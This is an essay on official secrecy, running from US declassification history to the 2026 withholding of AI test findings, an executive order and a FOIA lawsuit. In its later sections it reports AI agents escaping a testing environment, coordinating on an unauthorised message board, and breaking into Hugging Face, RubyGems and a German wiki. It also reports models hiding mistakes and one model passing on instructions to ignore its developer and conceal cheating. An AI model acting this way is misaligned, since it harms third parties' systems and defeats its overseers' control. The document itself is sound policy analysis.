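The Energy Department went much further with declassification than most agencies in the 1990s. On 7 December 1993, Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's energy secretary, revealed that the United States had carried out 204 secret underground nuclear tests and had deliberately exposed at least 18 people to dangerous radioactive material. The department also disclosed how much weapons-grade plutonium the country had produced and how much mercury it had used at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure* (1993), in the Los Angeles Times, reported that this was the most sweeping declassification in the department's history. O'Leary (1993), in *Openness*, gave the end of the Cold War as the reason.

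The drive released facts and also changed rules. New policies banned classifying information about the environment, safety and health, and the department began a fundamental review of its secrets that included outside experts and public comment. One environmental group had been about to sue the department but gave it more time. The Federation of American Scientists thought that none of these measures completely solved an important problem, but that together they showed serious intent. It also noted that opposition appeared within days of O'Leary's first press conference.

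The opponents had a reasonable worry about other agencies' files. Under the 1995 order, agencies were opening millions of pages at the National Archives, and some released whole collections without noticing that they contained nuclear secrets. In October 1998 Congress passed a law to prevent such releases, and the Energy Department, which had led the way in releasing information, began rechecking files that other agencies had already opened. Nobody withdrew O'Leary's revelations.

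The Department of Energy told Congress in one report that it had examined about 100 million more pages and found 840 containing nuclear secrets, or about 8 per million. Its twenty-fifth report lists 1,193 such pages out of 4 million, or about 300 per million. The nineteenth, which Aftergood (2006) summarised, gives 115 out of roughly 150,000, or about 750 per million. The rates probably differ because the department read some files closely and only surveyed others. ISOO counted just 35 million pages re-reviewed by April 2006.

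Most of these pages concerned the military use of nuclear weapons rather than how to build them, and the most common discovery was the location of an old weapons depot. When the board complained in 2012, the same category of secrecy still covered important information about how the Cuban missile crisis ended, although much of it was available from other sources. But the re-review also found some design information. If one page of that could help somebody build a bomb, finding it would justify the cost of reading thousands of others. The reports give only page counts, so they don't show how often the department found anything so dangerous.

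### Records that went back into storage

The Energy Department's checks came from a public law, but other agencies were secretly removing open records from the National Archives. In December 2005 Matthew Aid, the historian who had requested Hanyok's article on the Gulf of Tonkin, complained that files he knew to be public had disappeared. According to History News Network, the head of the Archives halted the withdrawals until ISOO could audit them.

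ISOO's *Withdrawal of Records from Public Access at the National Archives* (2006) found that ten separate efforts since 1999 had removed at least 25,315 records. The Air Force accounted for 17,702 of them. It had made an agreement with the Archives on how to withdraw records and classified that agreement Secret. The CIA also had a classified agreement with the Archives.

Some of the withdrawals began with mistakes over labels. Reviewers had marked paper tabs "D" or "R" in 55 boxes of State Department intelligence files, but the meanings of the letters changed between stages. "D" meant "deny" at some stages and "declassified" at others, while "R" meant either "release" or "refer" to another agency. As a result, the Archives opened records that the State Department and the CIA wanted to keep secret and withheld others that they wanted to release.

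The CIA then went well beyond correcting the error. It reviewed the first group of records it had withdrawn from those boxes and judged that 32% could be released in full and 68% in part, with less than 1% entirely classified. It withheld all of them anyway, plus an equally large group of unclassified records, to hide which ones contained secrets.

ISOO examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records:

| ISOO's judgement | Share of sample | Approximate records |
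|---|---|---|
| Clearly met the standard for classification | 64% | 866 |
| Questionable | 12% | 162 |
| Clearly should not have been withdrawn | 24% | 325 |

Both sides could use these figures. Nearly two thirds of the sampled records did contain properly classified information, so the agencies were right that hasty release had let secrets out. But ISOO counted a withdrawal as appropriate if anything in the record met the standard, even if the rest was harmless. In many of these cases, it thought that withdrawal did little good because the record had been published elsewhere, and that it could even draw attention to the secret. The CIA had also newly classified decades-old documents only because a CIA official's name was on the distribution list.

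A review of records at the Kennedy presidential library shows how much the "any information" rule matters. Library staff flagged 405 open records as possibly classified and consulted the agencies concerned. The agencies cleared 319, released 62 with parts blacked out, kept 18 fully classified, and had not decided on the other six. By ISOO's test, the 80 records withheld in whole or in part contained secrets, but the public could safely have read parts of 62 of them.

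The 64% doesn't necessarily apply to all 25,315 records. ISOO sampled each of the ten efforts, and the share of clearly justified withdrawals ranged from 50% to 98% among them. If ISOO sampled the smaller efforts more heavily than the Air Force's, the rate for all the records could be noticeably different.

After the audit, agencies accepted interim rules that required them to tell the public when they withdrew records and how many. ISOO's *FY 2009 Report of Withdrawals* is one of the resulting reports. Agencies can still withdraw records, but no longer under a secret agreement.

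### Releases that worked

The withdrawals were small compared with what agencies had released. Between 1995 and 2006, agencies declassified over a billion pages, almost four times as many as in the previous 15 years. They had long had the power to release old records, but the 1995 order made release the default and set a deadline. Agencies hired reviewers because secrets they hadn't reviewed in time could be released. The deadline probably explains some of the mistakes ISOO later found, since much of the wrongly released information came out in the first years, before agencies had trained people properly.

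Clinton's 1994 order had been simpler still. The National Archives and the agencies set aside the most sensitive groups of files and released the other 40 million pages, mostly without reading them. As of 1997, the commission had seen no sign that this exposed any real secrets, though nobody had yet checked.

Congress used a different method for records on the assassination of John F. Kennedy. A 1992 law created the Assassination Records Review Board, five private citizens with the power to require agencies to release secret records. An agency that disagreed could appeal only to the president. By early 1998 all of the board's formal decisions had stood, and no agency had appealed for almost two years. The law made more than three million pages public in its first few years. The board concluded that the government had "needlessly and wastefully" classified countless important records.

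Even so, agencies kept some Kennedy files secret for decades longer. The 1992 law set a final deadline of October 2017 but let the president postpone release, and both Donald Trump and Joe Biden did. In January 2025 Trump ordered the release of what remained, and the Archives published tens of thousands of pages that March. Some pages exposed the Social Security numbers of living people, which a slower review would probably have caught.

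Unlike in ordinary review, someone outside the agency's declassification office could insist on disclosure in these releases, whether a president, a cabinet secretary or an independent board. Records also came out unless somebody made a case for keeping them secret. In ordinary review, a record stays secret until everyone with a stake in it agrees to release it, and nobody gets into trouble if that takes thirty years. The commission noted that pressure from the public, the press or Congress was behind every success it described.

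Money matters less than agencies often claim. In 1995 the declassification staff of the National Archives released 111 million pages on a budget of $2 million, less than two cents a page. The Air Force won a government award for a programme staffed by reservists and run on computers that other offices had thrown away. These files may have been easier than most. But agencies could clear far more of the backlog for the same money if they accepted a small risk of mistakes with old and low-value records, though not with records that name informants.

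Secrecy is therefore hard to reverse, but governments have done it on a very large scale when someone with authority set a deadline and made release the default. Officials can't take back a release, so they have good reason to hesitate over anything that might still be dangerous.

But waiting also does permanent harm. If a document became 5% less useful to the public each year (an illustrative figure), releasing it after 25 years would provide about 28% of the benefit of releasing it immediately. The loss is greater for some documents, such as the Venona messages, because witnesses die before the release.

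## Which AI risk findings are withheld, by whom and on what grounds

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), posted the findings on its website. By November CAISI had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

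Some of what happened in between is documented in an executive order, letters from members of Congress and filings in a lawsuit. The rest comes from reporters' anonymous sources, some of whom probably had a stake in who would control AI testing.

### Executive Order 14409

Donald Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave officials until 1 August to create a secret process for measuring AI models and a voluntary process for getting early access to them.

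The secret part is "a classified benchmarking process" for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is also responsible for determining the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director and others. The NSA's intercepts were at the centre of the Gulf of Tonkin case.

Under the voluntary part, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The public may wait longer. The government's access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements that protect the developer's intellectual property. Depending on their terms, these requirements could also stop officials from discussing what they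 found.

Nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Even so, developers had reason to think that refusing could harm them. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a non-profit group in its lawsuit over the government's AI rules, states that ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave the AI company Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led it to suspend two of its models worldwide. The bureau lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

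The order's classified process covers only cyber capabilities. If a government test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is secret, it's for some reason other than this order. It's unclear how much of the cyber testing is secret. Officials could classify the tasks and publish the scores, or classify everything, including the names of the models that crossed the threshold. The order lets them share assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and doesn't mention the public.

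AI testing was not fully open before June either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that NIST already had agreements that gave it access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The government had been publishing some results by choice, so it could stop without changing any rule.

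### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt about a week after Trump signed the order, in a story that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. People familiar with the matter said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. The story also claims that in May, White House officials told the unit to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

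White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She did not address the instruction in her published remarks.

The story linked the halt to growing concern about national security, but some officials also saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. That would fit the older pattern of agencies using secrecy against rivals. However, anyone who lost influence because of the halt would have a reason to blame a turf fight, and it's unclear from the story which side its sources were on.

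Members of Congress then complained about the halt on the record. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, announced a letter of 30 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. In it, Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The letter only weakly supports the newspaper's account, since Budd may have learned of the halt from the same story.

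Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, made a narrower complaint in a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The announcement of his letter, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), refers to the absence of such information from the unit's latest work. CAISI may therefore have published something after June with this part left out, so the halt may not have been total over the summer.

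On 8 November, the Associated Press reported on the unit, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down the unit's findings, while others hoped that closer contact would bring it more attention and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit.

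The halt itself is therefore well supported, but the reason for it and the claim that Cairncross was involved rest on unnamed sources. The reported reason was also temporary. Officials were to set up the benchmarking process and the framework by 1 August, but 99 days later the unit still wasn't publishing. The government may regard the order as still being implemented, but a halt with no end date is easy to extend because nobody has to announce that it has lapsed.

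Lack of money doesn't explain why CAISI stopped publishing, since it published on the same $10 million annual budget before June. But it might have published less anyway, because it is small and has struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job in April after four days, according to Khanna, and his replacement resigned within months.

The AI risk assessments that CAISI finished after June have been withheld, but nobody has shown that an official classified them. If they weren't classified, they have no declassification date, and no one can appeal to ISCAP, the panel that can overrule agencies on classified records.

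### The framework that companies could read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Protect Democracy quotes the remark in its complaint.

The next day the White House went over the framework with a group of technology companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini (2026), in Fortune, described the document as a current draft rather than a finished policy, a distinction that later mattered in court.

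People briefed on the meetings soon described parts of the document. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed-source models, which developers don't release for others to download and run. A covered model also had to have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework did not clearly define "state of the art". The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering including open models too.

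A brief by Protect Democracy's lawyers, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026), collects other reported details of the 30-day review. During the review, the developer would restrict its own employees' access to the model and keep it in a high-security environment that logged every use. Officials from several parts of the government would carry out the review. All of this comes from anonymous sources.

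The Daily Signal reported that the administration's defenders wanted the framework kept private for national security reasons and because it was still changing. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that the White House also argued that some of the tests could contain classified information.

In a letter of 3 August, Senator Schiff's office (2026) asked senior officials for their policy on limiting access to AI models. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Trump to release the framework, in a letter that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right joined, Semafor reported. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

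Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of the reviews, or even disclose that a review took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but he did not disclose what the reviewers concluded about Astra's dangers.

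### What Protect Democracy asked for

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), it sought records of the framework's text, the companies involved, and the legal authority for it. It also sought records of the terms, companies and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. The White House had announced GOLD EAGLE in July under the same executive order.

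The group also asked the agencies to expedite its request, which the law allows when an organisation that informs the public shows urgency. Cairncross's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than the usual 20 working days because it had "limited resources" to search for the records. The science office asked the group to submit the request by another route. The Treasury and the export control bureau did not respond to the request for faster handling within the ten-day legal deadline.

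Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its motion for an injunction (Protect Democracy, 2026) asked the court to make the agencies finish searching for records by 15 September and, by the end of the month, release them or justify withholding them. The group excluded the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models from its request, and told the court that it wanted no classified information. It argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking and that officials had called the framework unclassified.

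The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get models early
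- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, claiming that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information confirms the refusal, but the details come from *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the government's letter and its attached index published by Bot Mutiny, a little-known site.

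The attachment is a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court case. In most lawsuits both sides can see the evidence, but in a FOIA case only the agency has read the documents. The index partly corrects this by listing each withheld record with a description, the exemption claimed and the reason. For the engineer's grid memo, the agency might list a ten-page memo of March 2026 about a flaw in electricity software, and claim that one paragraph would help attackers. A requester could then challenge the withholding of the other nine and a half pages without knowing which software the memo covers.

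How informative an index is depends on the agency that writes it. In a case summarised by the Justice Department (2025), an intelligence office withheld parts of a letter written by two senators. Its index linked to a redacted copy that the CIA had already released, so readers could at least see what another agency had thought safe to publish. The AI index gives readers much less to compare against.

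| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed | Government's description or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | The text of the framework |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 | Includes discussion of legal authority with government lawyers |
| 28 messages to AI developers, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | Names of trusted partners, derived from confidential customer lists |

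Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Exemption 3 protects information that another law shields from release, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law encourages companies to share information about cyber threats with the government, so the agencies would have to explain why it covers a set of rules for reviewing AI models. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Under Exemption 5, the government claimed privileges for communications with the president, internal deliberation and legal advice.

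Forlini's word "draft" matters for Exemption 5 because the deliberative process privilege generally protects advice that officials give before a decision, not the policy they adopt. The privilege is a weak reason to withhold the seven pages of 31 July if officials now apply them as rules, and a stronger one if officials are still revising them. The presidential communications privilege might cover a final document, but Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't specify which privilege the government claimed for which record.

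Even without the documents, the dates in the index show that officials were sending developers the names of approved partners by 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. This is consistent with the complaint, according to which the government first let only selected organisations regain access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. At least some decisions about who could use a powerful model therefore came before the rules for making them existed in their present form.

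The only record the government cited for the legal authority was a draft of the executive order from nine days before Trump signed it. A fuller legal memo may not exist, or an agency outside the lawsuit may hold it. The same could be true of the GOLD EAGLE terms, which don't appear in the index. Protect Democracy had not sued the NSA or the Department of Homeland Security, which both had a role in the order.

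None of the 30 records seems to be a test result, so even if Protect Democracy wins completely, the public will learn how the government reviews AI models and who gets early access to them, but not what the reviewers found. No court seems to have ruled on the exemptions by early December 2026.

### From "unclassified" to Exemption 1

In August, a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government claimed Exemption 1 for it, which covers only classified material. There are at least four possible explanations for this contradiction.

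The official, who has not been publicly named, made the remark offhand and may have been wrong or imprecise. But the remark agrees with the text of Trump's order, which calls for a classified benchmarking process and then describes the framework without using the word "classified."

Someone may have classified the framework after the remark. Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, allows this even after a member of the public has requested the document, provided the government hasn't officially released it to the public. The agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official must personally take part in the decision or direct it. Showing the framework to selected companies in a private meeting probably wouldn't count as releasing it to the public. If someone did classify it after the remark, there should be a record of who made the decision, when and why.

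Perhaps only part of the framework is classified. For example, one of the seven pages could state the classified threshold for covered models. The government would then be withholding that passage under Exemption 1 and the rest under Exemptions 3 and 5. This would make everyone's statements roughly consistent, but it would also mean that national security was not the reason for withholding most of the document.

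Or the government may have claimed an exemption that doesn't apply. Lawyers often list every ground they can, and a judge may reject some of them. In the B-29 case, the Air Force raised national security only after a judge had ruled against it on other grounds. The parallel is imperfect because people defending the framework's secrecy mentioned national security in early August, before Protect Democracy made its request.

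The messages to AI developers are harder to explain than the framework. Officials may share classified information only with people who have clearances, and they can't send it by ordinary e-mail. So either the developers had cleared staff and secure systems, or the messages weren't classified when officials sent them. The government might argue, as with the table of utilities, that each name is harmless but the full list would show attackers which organisations hold powerful models. But the reason given in the index, that the names come from confidential customer lists, sounds more like a commercial concern.

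Bot Mutiny quotes the government as warning of "grave damage to national security". This phrase matches none of the three classification levels and falls somewhere between Secret and Top Secret. The wording may just be careless, but readers can't tell from it how sensitive the government thinks the records are.

Of the four explanations, partial classification requires the fewest people to have been mistaken, but later classification is also quite plausible. Neither would prove overclassification, because a late decision can still be correct. The published accounts don't include the date when somebody first marked the framework as classified, and a judge could learn a lot from that date.

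### What developers disclose

Developers know more about their models than the government does, and they choose most of what the public learns. When a developer releases a major new model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Some state laws now require large developers to publish safety information but allow them to redact parts of it.

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best-known attempt to compare developers. It scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about how they build their models, what risks the models pose, and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 index used some different questions and included new companies, so the fall may overstate how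 much individual companies changed.

The index measures whether certain kinds of information are public, so a high score doesn't show that a company has published its most worrying results. Outsiders can't score a company on a test they don't know it ran. A company could also describe its risk testing in detail and still leave out a result that would delay a release.

Meta's report on its Code World Model, which names even the private tests, shows how much a developer can disclose without publishing dangerous material. Readers know what Meta looked for even when they can't see the questions. By contrast, Altman's remark about Astra disclosed little more than that a review had happened.

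Companies have been more open about some incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, described in Protect Democracy's complaint, explaining why its safeguards had failed. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. They concluded from about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

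Protect Democracy cites these reports as the kind of prompt disclosure that the government should match. They came out within about six weeks and include evidence as well as conclusions. But this attack had an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what developers do with a bad test result that only their own staff have seen.

Anthropic also reported in September that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. A company has some commercial reason to publish such findings, because they show its safeguards working, but much less reason to publish the attempts its safeguards missed.

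A developer that withholds a finding doesn't have to give a reason. Because FOIA does not apply to companies, it also doesn't have to produce a Vaughn index, the list of withheld records and the grounds for withholding each. The 30 records in the FOIA suit look like an unusual case of secrecy partly because the law forced the government to list them. The voluntary pact that Trump asked leading AI companies to accept in September relies on what he called "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the pact.

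### How the British institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI and publishes more of it, but keeps test materials such as its microbiology questions private. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. So less than two years before the halt, the American government was willing to publish findings about named American models.

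The institute's 2025 overview of two years of testing reports trends across many models. For example, the success rate on beginner-level cyber tasks rose from less than 10% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Publishing such trends lets the public see that the danger is growing without revealing to attackers which model to use or how to get around its safeguards. The trends are less useful to a hospital deciding whether to trust a particular product.

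The Associated Press estimates that the British institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget, so money probably explains some of the difference in output. It is not fully open either, since it chooses which results to publish. If it had found something alarming about a model and told only the developer, the public record would look the same as if it had found nothing.

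## Whether the lesson carries over to AI evaluation

By late 2026, the public evidence that anyone was hiding AI risk findings was fairly thin. It consisted mostly of a government unit that had stopped publishing, a review framework that few people had read, and company incidents that came out late. The case for worrying therefore rests largely on an analogy with official secrecy, which goes roughly like this:

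1. American official secrecy expanded, hid mistakes and outlasted its reasons because of officials' incentives, not because the secrets were military.
2. People who hold findings about dangerous AI have similar incentives.
3. Outsiders can't check enough of those findings to correct the result.
4. Governments and developers should therefore set limits on withholding before it becomes routine.

The Moynihan Commission's experience suggests that a time limit on secrecy is easier to adopt early. When the commission proposed a ten-year limit in 1997, agencies were already creating so many long-lasting secrets that the White House could plausibly object to the staff needed to justify them. A limit on withheld AI findings would start with far fewer documents, and nobody is yet used to working without one.

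### Whether incentives explain the American record

Some of the clearest cases of needless secrecy had little to do with military matters. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld its medical reports on plutonium because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity, and an intelligence agency classified an invitation to a family day. People could also needlessly withhold AI test scores.

But secrecy has sometimes shrunk, which is evidence against the theory that incentives always favour it. The best reply is that the successful reforms changed the incentives. After Bill Clinton's 1995 order made release the default for old records, agencies declassified them much faster. These were mostly the same agencies, with files on the same subjects, which suggests that the rules mattered a great deal. However, the end of the Cold War had also made many old files less dangerous.

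A more serious weakness is that nearly all of this evidence comes from security agencies. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much their subject matter contributed to overclassification. Some of the causes are also specific to classification. Companies label documents confidential, but no presidential order requires their staff to copy the label onto later documents that draw on them. A developer also usually owns its test reports, so it doesn't need three agencies to agree before releasing them.

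The enormous backlog of unreviewed files is the part of the American experience with secrecy least likely to recur at an AI company. Fear of blame carries over much more easily, because it doesn't depend on classification markings or security clearances.

### What developers gain and lose by publishing

The lesson applies directly to government testers because, if they classify a result, they do so under the same order as every other official, with the same lopsided penalties. It is harder to apply to developers because they can gain trust by publishing.

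On 16 September 2026 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unintended behavior by its models. It published six cases the same day. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes some unflattering ones, including models that hid mistakes from users. An unreleased model had also passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. Outsiders would probably never have found out about that case, so its publication is evidence that developers don't hide everything they can.

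The timing weakens the evidence. OpenAI had been under heavy scrutiny since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Earlier in September, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. CNA also notes that the company acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties had reported them.

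OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. It had often waited until it could put several cases in one report. This was more for convenience than concealment, but the public still got the information late. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

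A rough calculation suggests which findings a developer will be most tempted to withhold. Suppose a company cares only about its reputation. Admitting a bad finding now costs it A, having someone else expose the finding later costs it B, and the chance of exposure is q. The company does better by staying quiet when

q × B < A, or q < A ÷ B

If being exposed harms a developer four times as much as admitting a problem, the developer is better off staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. Agents that break into another company's servers leave traces there, so the chance might be 50%, and the developer should admit it. Only a few employees may know about a bad score in an internal test, so the chance might be 2%, and the developer gains by saying nothing. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is probably real. The developer has more to fear from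 being caught than the official in the penalty model did, but mainly when an outsider is likely to notice.

If candour earned a company enough trust to offset the damage from admitting a problem, A would be zero or less, and the company would publish whatever the odds of exposure. The answer therefore depends on how much customers and regulators reward candour, which nobody seems to have measured. A useful test will be whether OpenAI keeps publishing embarrassing cases after the press has lost interest. OpenAI's framework leaves the choice inside the company. Researchers report cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The company has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other outsiders.

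Another objection is that developers have withheld few findings so far. Nobody seems to have shown, for example, that a company released a model while hiding a test result that proved it was dangerous. A short list of known cases doesn't prove that hidden ones are rare, just as the four historical cases couldn't show how common cover-ups were. But the possibility of hidden cases isn't evidence that developers will withhold too much. That claim is based on their incentives and several late reports, which make it plausible but don't show how large the problem is.

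### What outsiders can test for themselves

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, whereas historians couldn't recreate the Air Force's accident report on the B-29. If a developer claims that its model can't help with cyberattacks, researchers can check the claim themselves. If the model can be downloaded, they can also remove its safeguards and see what it does without them. This access is probably the best reason to think AI findings will be harder to hide than government files.

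Outside testing has limits even for released models. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that performance varies substantially with the prompts, tools, time and expertise that testers bring. An outsider who fails to find a dangerous ability may not have looked hard enough, while the developer may already know how to bring it out.

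Outsiders normally can't test a model before its release, and some models are never released outside the company. Outsiders also can't switch off a closed model's safeguards, so they don't learn what it could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. The findings they miss are often the most important ones. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, in the Australian case below, OpenAI was running an internal-only model without the full set of safeguards in its public products. Researchers could not have learned how that model behaved by testing ChatGPT.

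Official oversight doesn't fill this gap in the United States. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, published in June, Hickok (2026) complained that the order setting up classified AI testing required no unclassified summary for Congress and gave no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She also wrote that nobody could obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Anyone can file a request, but Protect Democracy asked only for the surrounding framework and still received none of the 30 records.

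Journalists and victims have done better, as the German wiki and RubyGems cases show. They are good at noticing what a model has done to other people's computers, but they cannot know what it did in a private test.

The analogy is strongest for unreleased models, versions without safeguards and private test results, where developers can most easily stay silent without outsiders finding out. It's weak for downloadable models, which researchers can examine without the developer's cooperation.

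### Publishing can't be undone

Someone who accepts all this can still reject limits on secrecy by arguing that wrongly publishing a finding is worse than wrongly withholding it. A developer that wrongly keeps secret a method for getting a model to help make a pathogen can publish it next year, but nobody can take the method back once it is published. Defenders of classification make the same point about informants' names, and it is the best argument against early disclosure.

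The argument is right for hazardous methods. Suppose publishing a way around a model's safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million. The developer should fix the problem before publishing unless publishing sooner is worth more than $10 million to the public. That is unlikely, since most readers only need to know that the safeguards can fail. CSIS wants developers to disclose enough about their methods and limitations for auditors, but not instructions that would enable misuse.

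Publishing a conclusion about risk is much less dangerous than publishing instructions for an attack. Learning that a released model is good at a certain kind of attack might draw attackers' attention to it, but they could also find this out by trying the model. If the model is unreleased, they can't use it unless they steal it, though the announcement might encourage a hostile government to try.

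Safeguard failures fall in between. The exact words that defeat a filter are a method, and the developer has good reason to hide them while they still work. But customers who rely on the filter need to know that it can fail, and anyone harmed by a failure needs to know quickly. Software companies have long handled similar problems by telling the owner of a flawed system first and the public after the repair. Irreversible harm is a reason to delay publishing the details until the safeguard is repaired, but not to leave the affected people uninformed or keep the secret indefinitely.

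Some findings are useful mainly before a model's release, when a regulator might still object or a hospital might choose another product. Withholding these can also do permanent harm. If a finding lost half its practical value every six months (another invented figure), the share left after t years would be

(½)^(2t)

After two years, that is about 6%. After ten years, the default classification period, it is about one millionth. Historians would still want the finding, but nobody could use it to decide whether to deploy the model.

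The irreversibility argument also depends on someone lifting the secrecy once the danger has passed. The law may allow that, but the backlog of old American files shows that it often doesn't happen for decades unless someone sets a deadline.

### The case for government discretion

In August 2026, a Semafor columnist defended the White House's decision not to publish its framework for reviewing new AI models. He conceded that the secrecy didn't inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines or tests cars this way. But he thought the government wasn't concealing anything because "there isn't a ball to hide yet." In his view, nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and private companies understand AI safety better than officials do. He thought the real purpose of the reviews was to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could help it attack and defend computer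 systems, and that it would want to keep that private anyway.

He compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and scientific progress to make safe.

The two parts of this defence are not very consistent. If officials have no real method yet, publishing their rules would reveal little. If they are getting a valuable head start, they have good reason to hide what they learn about cyberattacks, but not how companies submit models or what happens during a review. The comparison with aviation can also support publication, because flying became safer partly through investigators publishing what they learned from crashes. The columnist himself noted that people with the worst fears about AI think it would be too dangerous for the world to learn from accidents this time.

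Still, he may be right that officials are improvising rather than covering something up. That would be a decent reason to withhold a draft briefly, but not to hide rules that companies already follow.

Critics worry that the secrecy harms credibility and fairness between companies. Hickok accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she argues that drug approvals and vehicle safety decisions are more trustworthy because they involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review. She predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. She gives no evidence that the secrecy has deterred any foreign buyer, and a country with its own testers, such as Britain, can partly check for itself. But an agency that publishes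 nothing can't reassure the public even when its results are good.

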